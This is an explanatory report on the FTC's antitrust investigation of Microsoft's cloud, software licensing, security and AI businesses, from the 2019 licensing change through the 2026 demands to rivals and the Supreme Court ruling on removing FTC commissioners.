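# The FTC's antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses

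## Complaints about Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses before November 2024

In November 2024 reporters learned that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing, security software and artificial intelligence (AI). Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is the second largest after Amazon Web Services (AWS), and AI companies depend on cloud services to train and run their models. The FTC wants to know whether Microsoft has used its hold on older kinds of software to win customers in these newer markets.

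The investigation is confidential, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. The complaints that preceded it are mostly public, and many stem from a change Microsoft made to its licences in 2019.

### The FTC and the law it enforces

The FTC shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. By statute, it has up to five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. Its main antitrust power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The FTC (2025) explains that this phrase covers any conduct that would violate the older Sherman Act. Courts have read it to cover somewhat more, but how much more has long been disputed.

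To prove monopolization, an offence under the Sherman Act, an enforcer must first show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, meaning the power to raise prices or keep competitors out. Courts seldom find this power in a company with less than half of the market's sales. The enforcer must then show that the company gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. Being large or charging high prices is not illegal by itself.

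Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. To prove it, an enforcer has to show that the two products are separate, that the seller imposed the condition, that it has market power in the first product, and that the practice affects a substantial amount of trade in the second. Bundling, or selling several products together at an attractive price, is harder to challenge because the customer can still buy them separately.

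Some of the complaints against Microsoft fit these tests better than others. Most were that Microsoft used its strength in one kind of software to win business elsewhere. US courts do not treat this as an offence in itself. Under the Sherman Act, the enforcer must show that the conduct protects the original monopoly or gives the company a realistic chance of monopolizing the second market. In cloud computing, Microsoft trailed AWS. In June 2023 the trade publication CIO Dive, citing Synergy Research Group, put Microsoft's share at 23%, against 32% for AWS and 10% for Google.

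An FTC investigation usually starts with informal interviews of competitors and customers. If the staff need more, they can use civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas and compel the recipient to hand over documents, testify or answer written questions. A recipient can ask the commission to narrow or cancel a demand, and the FTC must go to federal court to enforce one. As *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026) describes, the staff then decide whether to recommend a complaint, and the commissioners vote. To bring a case, the commissioners need only "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law. The FTC must later prove its case before an administrative judge at the agency or in federal court. The commissioners can also drop the matter without telling anyone.

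In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft over its treatment of Netscape, whose web browser threatened to make Windows less important because programs could run on the browser instead. Microsoft had built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, stopped computer makers from removing it, and struck deals with internet providers to favour it. A trial judge ruled against the company in 2000 and ordered its breakup. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the core finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, but threw out the breakup order. It also sent back the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows, to be heard again under a more demanding test. The Justice Department dropped that claim and settled. The settlement, which a court approved in 2002, barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed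 rival software and required it to share the technical information rivals' programs needed to work with Windows.

### The 2019 licensing change

Windows Server is the version of Windows for servers, the computers that run companies' internal applications and store their files. Traditionally, a company bought a licence once and installed the software on its own hardware. Many companies also paid for Software Assurance, a subscription that adds upgrades and other rights. Microsoft's terms determined whether companies could keep using those licences when they moved to a cloud.

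The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that Microsoft's licensing harms competition, and it traced the history of the licensing terms during its inquiry. According to the CMA's *Licensing working paper* (2024), customers generally could not use their existing licences on the ordinary services of Azure's rivals, where customers share machines, but could use them on dedicated machines, which a cloud provider reserves for a single customer. AWS advertised this in *Fact-checking the truth on TCO for running Windows workloads in the cloud*, an undated post apparently from before the terms changed. The company told customers that they could bring Windows Server licences to its dedicated machines even without Software Assurance, and could run more copies for less money than on Azure.

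On October 1, 2019, Microsoft stopped applying its old outsourcing rights to dedicated machines at four "Listed Providers": Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Microsoft itself. Microsoft (2019) had announced the change two months earlier. Older licences kept these rights only for versions of the software that already existed, so customers who upgraded came under the new rule.

Microsoft was on its own list, but this made little difference to Azure. Customers with Software Assurance could still use their Windows Server licences on dedicated Azure machines through the Azure Hybrid Benefit (Microsoft, 2019). They could not take the same licences to the other three providers, even with Software Assurance.

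A company that wants a current version of Windows Server on Amazon's or Google's cloud therefore has to rent it from them. Amazon and Google pay Microsoft for the software under a separate agreement and charge the customer for it, so the customer pays once for the licence it owns and again through the rental. Microsoft also changed the rental price. The CMA's *Summary of hearing with Microsoft on Tuesday 16 July 2024* (2024) records Microsoft's explanation that it revised AWS's terms in 2019 after realizing that AWS was making significant margins on Microsoft's software. It set the new prices so that AWS would earn about what it earned on other companies' products.

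Microsoft defends the rule on dedicated machines as closing a loophole. The old terms existed for traditional outsourcing firms that managed a customer's servers, and Microsoft argued to the CMA that AWS and Google were using them to run what was in effect a public cloud at on-premises prices. AWS's advertising lends this some support. But the loophole explains why Microsoft wanted payment for cloud use, not why a customer with Software Assurance does not have to pay again on Azure. Microsoft told the CMA that the Azure Hybrid Benefit is a discount, which Amazon and Google could match. It also raised the risk of piracy, arguing that a rival provider would struggle to check that a customer's existing licence was not still in use elsewhere.

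### What the difference costs

A firm that already owns Windows Server licences with Software Assurance may want to move one server to the cloud. Microsoft's *Azure v/s AWS*, a sales slide deck with prices from June 2022, compares prices for almost exactly this case. Its example is a machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, running around the clock under a three-year commitment.

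On Azure, the firm uses its licences and pays only what Microsoft charges for the same machine running Linux, a free operating system. On AWS, it can't use those licences and pays a rate that includes Windows. If it runs the 2012 version of Windows Server, it also has to buy extended security updates, which are free on Azure. Microsoft's headline was that AWS is "up to 5 times more expensive", but the slides give no dollar amounts.

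Google used this advertisement against Microsoft. In September 2024 it filed a complaint with the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Two Google executives wrote in *Google Cloud files complaint with European Commission regarding Microsoft’s anti-competitive licensing practices* (Zavery and Brady, 2024) of a 400% markup that Microsoft "admits". This matches the fivefold figure, since $500 is 400% more than $100. They blamed the 2019 terms, which is only partly right, because the slides compare ordinary shared machines, where Windows Server owners already had to pay again before 2019. The 2019 terms removed the cheaper option of a dedicated machine.

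The fivefold figure is also a poor guide to what a typical customer pays. Microsoft told the CMA that the figure applies to a niche scenario, in which a customer runs old software that needs extra security updates. Amazon had made a similar objection to an earlier version of the claim, which concerned software from 2008. AWS calculated that the security updates made up more than half of the supposed difference, and complained that Microsoft had left Software Assurance out of the Azure cost. If the same proportion held in the example, removing the updates would cut the AWS bill from $500 to less than $300, which could still leave a large gap. Both companies had reasons to skew the figure, since AWS was trying to sell its own service and Microsoft was by then answering a regulator about a claim it had made to win customers.

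A price gap matters to antitrust law only if it weakens competition, and the CMA described two ways it could. Rivals might pass their higher costs on to customers, which would ease the pressure on Azure, or lose so many customers that they could no longer match Azure's scale. Google Cloud (2024) responded that the damage was already visible. It cited CMA data showing that Microsoft took 60–70% of revenue from new UK cloud customers in 2022 and Google took 5–10%, and called licensing the only reasonable explanation. Microsoft's decades of relationships with corporate IT departments are another reasonable explanation, and Microsoft suggested to the CMA that Google had served such customers poorly. Microsoft also argued that its fees are small compared with Amazon's and Google's total cloud revenue, and that both companies were still growing and investing heavily.

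Smaller European providers had complained before Google did. Aruba, OVHcloud and a Danish trade group went to the European Commission in 2021, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that some of their claims were valid. In October 2022 Microsoft relaxed its terms for providers that were not on its list, but the terms for Amazon, Google and Alibaba did not change. A trade association, Cloud Infrastructure Services Providers in Europe, filed another complaint that November and withdrew it in July 2024 after reaching a deal with Microsoft. Google then filed its own complaint, which Microsoft predicted would fail, according to ABC News' *Google complains about Microsoft cloud tactics to European Union antitrust watchdog*. Google withdrew the complaint on November 28, 2025, without a ruling. In a note added to Zavery and Brady's post, Google explained that the Commission was going to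 assess cloud practices in a separate process, and said that Google stood by its arguments.

### The FTC's 2023 inquiry into cloud computing

In the United States, Google had taken its case to the FTC a year earlier. In March 2023, FTC staff published a request for information about cloud computing, asking how much parts of the economy relied on a few providers, whether customers could negotiate their contracts, what incentives led customers to buy more from a single provider, and how AI products depended on particular clouds. Responses were voluntary, and staff did not accuse any company of wrongdoing in the request.

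In June, Google sent the FTC an 11-page letter accusing Microsoft, Oracle and other established software sellers of trying to turn "on-premises software monopolies into anticompetitive cloud monopolies", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google accuses Microsoft of anti-competitive cloud practices in FTC letter*. Google argued that companies with years of Microsoft software face its licensing restrictions when they first move to a cloud, and tend to stay with that cloud afterward. As the smallest of the three big providers, Google stood to gain from any rule that made it easier to use several clouds at once. Microsoft and AWS told the FTC that the market was competitive, and Microsoft told CIO Dive that it had already changed its terms to address licensing concerns.

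The FTC received 102 comments, and its staff summarized them in November 2023. Most concerned competition, and the staff listed software licensing first among the recurring complaints. The staff also described egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and contracts that give discounts for a minimum level of spending. On AI, some commenters worried about investors who fund AI developers with credits that work only on the investor's own cloud. The staff did not endorse any of these complaints and ended with questions, including whether "certain business practices are inhibiting competition".

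### Free security upgrades for US agencies

Another complaint concerned Microsoft's business with the federal government. In November 2024, shortly before news of the investigation broke, the news organization ProPublica reported how Microsoft had expanded that business from 2021 onwards. At the time, many federal employees used a licence that covered Windows and Office programs such as Word and Outlook. After several serious cyberattacks, Microsoft offered free, limited-time upgrades that added its more advanced security products to those licences, and it supplied consultants to install them. Much of the government accepted, including every military service in the Defense Department.

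When the free period ended, the agencies began to pay. Former sales leaders told ProPublica they had expected this because the products would be so difficult to replace once they were in place. The upgrades pushed out some existing security vendors, and because some of the new products ran on Azure, they also took business from AWS. Some of Microsoft's lawyers had antitrust concerns about the deals.

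Microsoft answered that it had structured the offer to avoid antitrust concerns and that its only goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration for better security. Its spokesperson later told Feiner that agencies remained "free to engage with other vendors". If so, a tying claim would be hard to make, since Microsoft did not require anyone to take the security products to keep Office. The episode is better evidence of how costly it is to leave Microsoft's products once they are installed. Microsoft's former salespeople are the most useful witnesses on that point.

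### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's position in AI rested largely on its partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced another investment, reportedly of $10 billion. Because OpenAI used Azure, much of what it spent on computing came back to Microsoft as cloud revenue. Microsoft also gained the right to build OpenAI's models into its own products.

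In January 2024 Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, warned that deals of this kind might let large companies "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (quoted in Daniel, 2024, *FTC Chair Lina Khan plans to go after Big Tech’s ‘mob boss’*). That month the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and the AI developer Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships as part of a 6(b) study, which gathers information about an industry and is not a law enforcement case.

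The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce federal antitrust law, and they normally agree on one agency to lead so that a company does not face two investigations of the same conduct. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that they had divided responsibility for investigating the AI industry. The Justice Department, which had brought the 1998 antitrust case against Microsoft, would take the lead on the chip maker Nvidia, and the FTC would take the lead on Microsoft and OpenAI.

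## The investigation opens: what the FTC asked Microsoft in late 2024

The FTC's investigation of Microsoft became public through press reports, not an agency announcement, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. On November 14, 2024, the Financial Times reported that the agency was preparing an investigation of Microsoft's cloud business. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *US regulators plan to investigate Microsoft’s cloud business* (2024). People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that the FTC was examining whether Microsoft abused its power in productivity software, such as Word and Excel, to keep customers from moving their data off Azure. Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan to Investigate Microsoft Cloud Business* (2024) listed the suspected tactics: sharply raising subscription fees for customers who left, charging steep exit fees, and making Office 365 incompatible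 with rival clouds.

On November 27, Bloomberg reported that the investigation was open and much broader. In the story, which also ran as Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024), unnamed people described a demand for information hundreds of pages long. One of them said Khan had approved it. FTC staff had drafted it after more than a year of informal interviews with Microsoft's competitors and business partners. Reuters confirmed the investigation through its own source, in a story that ran as Arab News' *Microsoft faces wide-ranging US antitrust probe* (2024), and so did the Associated Press, in ABC News' *FTC opens Microsoft antitrust investigation*. All these sources were anonymous, so they may overlap.

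Microsoft at first declined to comment. On December 3 its deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, asked the FTC's inspector general to investigate whether FTC management had leaked confidential information in breach of the agency's own rules, according to the technology news site GeekWire. In her message, which she also posted on LinkedIn, she wrote that Microsoft had learned of the demand from Bloomberg's article and still could not get a copy almost a week later. No outcome of her request is publicly known.

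Alaily's message contradicts Bloomberg's story on whether the FTC had sent the demand by November 27. Bloomberg's source may have known only that Khan had signed it. Bloomberg's reporters later saw a copy of the demand, and in March 2025 a Microsoft spokesman told them the company was "working cooperatively with the agency".

### The contents of the demand

*Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) gives the fullest public account of what the FTC wanted, based on a copy of its civil investigative demand. Most of the questions concerned how Microsoft licenses its software, particularly for use in the cloud. About a third concerned AI. The FTC asked what Microsoft had spent on training models and obtaining data, as far back as 2016. It also wanted details of the company's data centers and its struggle to find enough computing power for its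 customers. Some of the questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled AI work of its own after deciding to invest in OpenAI.

A demand shows only roughly what any eventual case might cover, because staff ask broadly at the start. Microsoft may also have sought to narrow this one, as Nylen and colleagues noted. The FTC has not publicly set out its theories of harm, or how it thinks particular practices damage competition. Bloomberg's two reports suggest five, concerning licensing, bundling, Microsoft's profits, its abandoned AI projects and the form of the OpenAI deal.

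### Licensing that steers customers to Azure

The complaints about licensing covered security updates as well as price. Google told the European Commission that customers on rival clouds received updates later and in more limited form, according to Arab News. NetChoice, a lobbying group that represents Amazon and Google among others, called the scale and consequences of Microsoft's licensing decisions "extraordinary".

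The FTC would first have to decide which monopoly to allege. The early press reports mention productivity software, while Google's complaint was about Windows Server, and proving monopoly power in one market does not prove it in the other. An argument that the licensing terms were about to give Microsoft a second monopoly, in cloud computing, would be weak while Microsoft trailed AWS.

The more promising argument resembles the one in the 1998 case. A company that moves to Google's or Amazon's cloud may also find it easier to replace Windows Server or Office, so terms that keep it on Azure could protect the older products. The FTC would need internal documents or customer testimony to show that this happens.

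Microsoft could reply that US antitrust law rarely requires a company to help its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court took a narrow view of when a monopolist must deal with competitors, and Microsoft does license Windows Server to Amazon and Google, though they dislike the price. This argument is a strong defence of the prices Microsoft charges other cloud providers, but a weaker defence of its rule on existing licences, because that rule restricts what customers can do with software they have already paid for.

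### Bundling of Office, security software and Entra ID

Bloomberg's sources said a key focus was Microsoft's bundling of Office and security software with its cloud services. Part of the investigation concerned Entra ID, which checks the identity of users who log in to cloud software. Companies that sell competing identity and security products complained that Microsoft's bundles made it harder for them to compete. Slack and Zoom had made a similar complaint about Teams, the video-conferencing program that Microsoft gave away with Word and Excel. In both cases, competitors had to persuade customers to pay for a product when they already had Microsoft's version.

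Selling identity software also makes it easier to sell other products. Companies that use Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office, log their employees in through Entra ID and can then conveniently connect other applications to the same system.

The FTC could treat the bundling of Entra ID with Office as tying if it showed that customers cannot get Office without Entra ID and that the two are separate products. If customers can buy them separately, the FTC would have to challenge the bundle discount instead, and courts disagree about how to judge such discounts. The federal appeals court for the western states, including Washington, where Microsoft is based, subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition, then asks whether the result is below cost.

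Suppose Office costs $30 a month, security software costs $12, and the two together cost $33. The $9 discount effectively lowers the price of the security software to $3. If Microsoft spends $5 to supply it, an equally efficient competitor could not match the offer without losing money. But an extra copy of a program costs very little to supply, so Microsoft could often pass this test even with a steep discount.

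Microsoft could also argue that customers gain from cheaper products that work well together. The appeals court that heard the 1998 case was reluctant to condemn adding new functions to software without considering the benefits, so it ordered a more demanding test for the tying claim.

### Why security failures entered a competition case

The FTC's interest in Microsoft's cloud business grew after a string of security incidents involving the company's products, according to Fortune. Poor security can be evidence of market power, although it is not itself an antitrust offence. A supplier that repeatedly fails its customers would normally lose some of them, just as it would if it raised its prices. People familiar with the demand said the FTC saw Microsoft's security failures, combined with its size as a government contractor, as an example of its market power. US agencies continued to buy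 billions of dollars of its software and cloud services, and the upgrades that ProPublica described left many agencies more dependent on Microsoft after the attacks.

To use this in court, the FTC would have to show that customers wanted to leave but could not at a reasonable cost. Microsoft could answer that customers stayed because they valued the products, and that attackers concentrate on the most common software.

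Reliance on a few suppliers also makes each failure more damaging. FTC staff had warned in November 2023 that trouble at one cloud provider could have "a cascading impact on the economy". Bloomberg cited the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, which affected millions of Windows devices. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an independent security company, caused that crash, so it shows how many organizations depend on Windows but is weak evidence about Microsoft's own security.

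### Profits from other businesses as an edge in AI

The FTC wrote in the demand that it wanted to determine whether Microsoft's profits from its other businesses give it an edge over other AI companies. They almost certainly do, because few AI developers could raise as much money alone as Microsoft spends. FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2024, nearly all of it for cloud computing and AI.

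An advantage of this kind is legal. The FTC would have to prove that Microsoft used the money to exclude competitors, most obviously by selling AI services below cost with a realistic prospect of raising prices after those competitors left the market. The cost records the FTC requested would help show whether Microsoft did this.

Microsoft could reply that established companies normally use the profits from old products to develop new ones. Its largest competitors do the same. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13 billion on capital investment in the same quarter. A small AI developer is at a disadvantage against all these companies, so the theory better describes a problem with the industry than an offence by Microsoft.

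The FTC asked about data centers to understand the costs behind cloud services, according to Nylen and colleagues. The answers could also matter for a claim of foreclosure, meaning that Microsoft cut rivals off from something they need. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that "we are constrained on AI capacity", so it had to choose who got computing power. The FTC would need evidence that Microsoft refused capacity to OpenAI's competitors in order to weaken them. The shortage is an innocent explanation for any refusal, and Amazon reported a shortage as well.

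### The end of Microsoft's own AI projects

Microsoft had worked on AI for more than two decades before its large investment in OpenAI in January 2023. It then pulled back from developing the same technology itself. Nylen and colleagues reported that the FTC saw this as a warning sign. If Microsoft had continued, customers might have had one more independent developer to choose from.

However, companies are free to close projects, so the FTC would have to connect the cuts to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI and show that Microsoft would probably have become a significant competitor without it. Nylen and colleagues also supplied the best argument against such a case. Microsoft's AI work was scattered across several divisions, its results disappointed chief executive Satya Nadella, and the company feared it was falling behind Google. If Microsoft's own projects were likely to fail, the deal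 with OpenAI may have increased competition by giving Google a stronger challenger.

Microsoft continued some AI development of its own. It kept working on a series of models called Phi, and in March 2024 it hired the chief executive of the AI startup Inflection to run its consumer AI business. But the hiring was part of a $650 million deal with Inflection that the FTC was also examining, and it is weak evidence of independent development because Microsoft had again turned to another developer for AI expertise.

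### Whether the OpenAI deal avoided merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large mergers and acquisitions. Microsoft did not notify competition regulators before investing in OpenAI. Nylen and colleagues wrote that the FTC was investigating whether the companies had structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation.

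To prove that Microsoft broke the notification rules, the FTC would have to show that the rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, a limited liability company. The buyer of a stake in such a company generally has to notify only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or to half of the assets if the company dissolves. Whether the rules applied therefore depended on the exact terms of Microsoft's stake, and in January 2025 FTC staff wrote that they knew of no public disclosure about the nature of its ownership.

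The FTC could also challenge the investment itself. The Clayton Act bans acquisitions, including partial ones, that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the buyer had to give notice. The agency would have to prove that the investment was likely to harm competition, so Microsoft's abandoned projects and its influence over OpenAI would again be relevant. Microsoft could point out that it had only a nonvoting observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

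### The January 2025 staff report on AI partnerships

On January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office, the FTC published its staff's findings from the 6(b) study of AI partnerships that it had begun a year earlier. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC said these partnerships together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The five companies had to hand over their agreements, explain the reasons for them, and supply documents about exclusivity, influence over the partner and effects on competition. Staff used what the companies submitted through September 2024 and public information through January 2025. They did not collect evidence from other companies in the market.

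According to FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and could reportedly receive up to $92 billion of its profits. OpenAI had committed to spend "billions" on Azure. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI. Staff thought contracts and technical work could make it hard for an AI developer to switch cloud providers. In July 2019, OpenAI had agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. Microsoft seemed to be the less dependent of the two companies. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

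All of this came from public sources. Most of what staff learned from confidential documents appears in the report without company names, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns Microsoft. Executives at one cloud company agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI did not make sense when they had already invested in a partner. A cloud company also described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. These remarks suggest that a partnership can either take the place of a cloud company's own competing model or support the company while it develops one.

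Staff were concerned that the cloud companies might use sensitive information from their partners to build competing products, or limit the computing power available to other developers. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power. But staff did not conclude that the partnerships had caused this. They did not define an antitrust market or assess whether anyone had broken the law, and wrote that the effect on competition was "beyond the scope" of their work. The report helps explain why the FTC was asking about Microsoft and OpenAI, but would be weak evidence in a case against them.

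Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, voted to publish the report but objected to the part about possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation based on a quick, narrow study, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not blunt the threat by controlling AI innovators. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, shared his objection, but Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also wrote that the report left no doubt about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI markets.

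### The court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit

A week before the report came out, the FTC and the Justice Department had addressed another part of the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing both companies and argued, among many other claims, that they had violated antitrust law by sharing board members. The Clayton Act generally bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. Competitors could use such an arrangement to coordinate or exchange sensitive information, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that they did.

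According to Musk's complaint, Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI from March 2017 to March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the claims moot because Hoffman and Templeton had both left.

The Department of Justice and the FTC rejected that argument in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They wrote that a resignation does not by itself end such a claim, since a company might break the same law again or still hold sensitive information. They added that an observer can count as a director in some circumstances. The agencies took no position on Musk's factual allegations, including whether the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI amounted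 to "an unregulated merger".

The ban on shared directors applies only if Microsoft and OpenAI compete, yet the FTC suspected that Microsoft had given up competing with OpenAI. Both could be true of different products. Microsoft could have cut back its own language models while still selling Copilot, its AI assistant, to customers who might otherwise have paid for ChatGPT.

Ferguson and Holyoak supported the filing. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) said he would have left out the argument that shared directors can also violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. He was not sure it described the law correctly. The law firm Cadwalader noted that the commission was still unanimous in its view of board observers, and thought the FTC was unlikely to change its position on shared directors under its incoming Republican majority.

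## The investigation under Andrew Ferguson, 2025 and 2026

Andrew Ferguson kept the Microsoft investigation going after Donald Trump made him chair of the FTC in January 2025. In March, people familiar with the matter told Nylen and colleagues that staff were still meeting companies and other groups to gather information. One company had heard from the FTC regularly about Microsoft's licensing, and its lawyers had discussed with the agency what a formal request might cover. The FTC had already sent the company a shorter list of questions requesting documents it had given to other regulators. The agency also wanted to know about licensing changes Microsoft planned for later that year.

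Ferguson told CNBC that month that "Big Tech is one of our main priorities", according to Axios. His agenda differed from Khan's. He wanted to pursue what he saw as political bias by large technology companies, seemed friendlier to mergers, and did not regard the FTC as an AI regulator. His concern about bias does little to explain why he continued the Microsoft investigation, because the company sells mostly to businesses and, as Feiner noted, has largely avoided the fights over content moderation.

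Ferguson brought in Daniel Guarnera from the Justice Department to run the Bureau of Competition, which handles the FTC's antitrust work. Guarnera had worked on the department's cases against Google and Apple.

### The demands to Microsoft's competitors

Little more became public until February 2026, when Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) described a new round of civil investigative demands. The FTC had sent them in the preceding weeks to companies that compete with Microsoft in business software and cloud computing. One unnamed source said at least half a dozen companies had received them. In June, Feiner added details in The Verge from an industry source who had reviewed the demands, and The Verge verified the document.

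The demands generally ran to more than 15 pages and more than 15 questions, many with several parts. Their stated purpose was to determine whether Microsoft had used unfair methods of competition in its cloud, software products and related services. "Unfair methods of competition" is broad language from Section 5, so it does not show what kind of case the FTC is considering.

On licensing, the FTC was looking for evidence that Microsoft makes Windows, Office and other products harder to use on rival clouds. One of Bloomberg's sources said many of the questions appeared to echo the work of UK regulators. Competitors can supply evidence that may not be in Microsoft's own files, such as which customers they lost and the reasons those customers gave.

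The FTC also asked about interoperability, or how well Microsoft's products work with other companies' products. Microsoft has said that some of its products do not work fully on rival clouds because certain features rely on different underlying technology. Engineers at a competing cloud provider could tell the FTC whether this is a real technical limit or one that Microsoft could easily remove.

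The FTC also asked about the costs and obstacles companies face when they enter or expand in Microsoft's markets. The answers matter for proving monopoly power, since even a company with a very large market share has little power over prices if new competitors can easily enter. The FTC requested the recipients' business plans, product roadmaps, prices, discounts and profits, as well as their own plans to bundle products. If Microsoft's competitors sell similar bundles, that could help Microsoft argue that bundling is a normal way to compete in business software.

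The FTC's questions about AI mainly concerned bundling. The agency asked what it was like to compete against companies that combine extra features or services with an AI product or with software like Microsoft 365. Bloomberg's sources said the FTC was interested in how Microsoft bundles AI, security and identity software into Windows and Office. Copilot is the obvious example, since a business may already have it in the programs it uses when a competitor tries to sell it another AI assistant. But a tying claim would fail wherever Microsoft sells Copilot as an optional extra.

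### How the new demands differ from the 2024 one

The 2024 demand to Microsoft was far longer than the 2026 demands, but licensing and bundling were prominent in both rounds. The accounts of the 2026 demands do not mention several of the earlier topics: what Microsoft spent on training models, its shortage of computing power, the AI projects it abandoned, and whether it structured the OpenAI deal to avoid merger review.

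The FTC may still be investigating those topics. Microsoft's competitors would have few records of why Microsoft cancelled a project or how it negotiated with OpenAI, so the FTC had little reason to ask them.

The topics that Feiner's source disclosed also didn't include government contracts or cybersecurity. Competitors could have told the FTC about these topics, because Microsoft's free upgrades for federal agencies had displaced some of their products. The FTC may have stopped treating Microsoft's security failures as evidence of market power and moved towards a narrower complaint about bundled security software. This is only a possibility, because the public account of the FTC's questions is incomplete.

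William Kovacic, a law professor at George Washington University and a former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies tend to gather this kind of information early in an investigation. He thought the FTC was trying to work out which companies matter in these markets and how important tactics like bundling are. He suggested that the agency might see AI either as part of an illegal tying arrangement or as an important competitive advantage. His reading fits Bloomberg's report that the FTC was accelerating the investigation, since the staff could be working faster and still be far from recommending a lawsuit.

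### A commission of two Republicans

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Melissa Holyoak left late that year to become US attorney for Utah, so the only remaining commissioners were Ferguson and Mark Meador, a Republican with a background in antitrust. The law firm Steptoe wrote in *And Then There Were Two* that the two appeared to agree on law enforcement and policy.

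Bloomberg's *Trump Nominates WeatherTech’s MacNeil to Be FTC Commissioner* (2026) reported in January that Trump had chosen David MacNeil, who runs a car accessories company, to replace Holyoak. The commission still had only two members in June. Appel's *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (2026) reported that in November Trump also nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the agency.

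Feiner pointed out that no minority commissioners remained to object to closing the Microsoft case or to publicize the decision, so a commission without Democrats could more easily close it unnoticed. Ferguson had used a minority commissioner's right to publish a dissent in January 2025, when he criticized the staff report on AI partnerships. A two-member commission would need both votes to sue, because a tie does not authorize a complaint.

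### The Supreme Court ends the FTC's independence

The FTC Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Supreme Court had upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Slaughter sued over her dismissal, and a trial judge ordered the government to reinstate her. The Supreme Court put that order on hold and took up the case, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts.

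On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 for Trump. It overruled the 1935 decision and held that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The president can therefore fire a commissioner over a disagreement about a single case. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter had argued that it was vital for the court to preserve the agency's independence.

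Ferguson had wanted this outcome. Shortly before the ruling, he told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he had "zero concern" about the president's power to fire commissioners, and that a Democratic president could use it against him. At a Senate hearing in April, he and Meador had both said they would leave quietly if that happened (Vasant and Weingarten, 2026, *US FTC chair, commissioner concede to leaving quietly if fired*). Democrats at the hearing questioned whether the two would enforce the law independently of Trump (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

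The ruling removed one of the main reasons for having a second antitrust agency alongside the Justice Department. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reported that in September Ferguson defended the FTC's continuing role even though it was now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department was. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expected the FTC's enforcement to shift more when administrations change.

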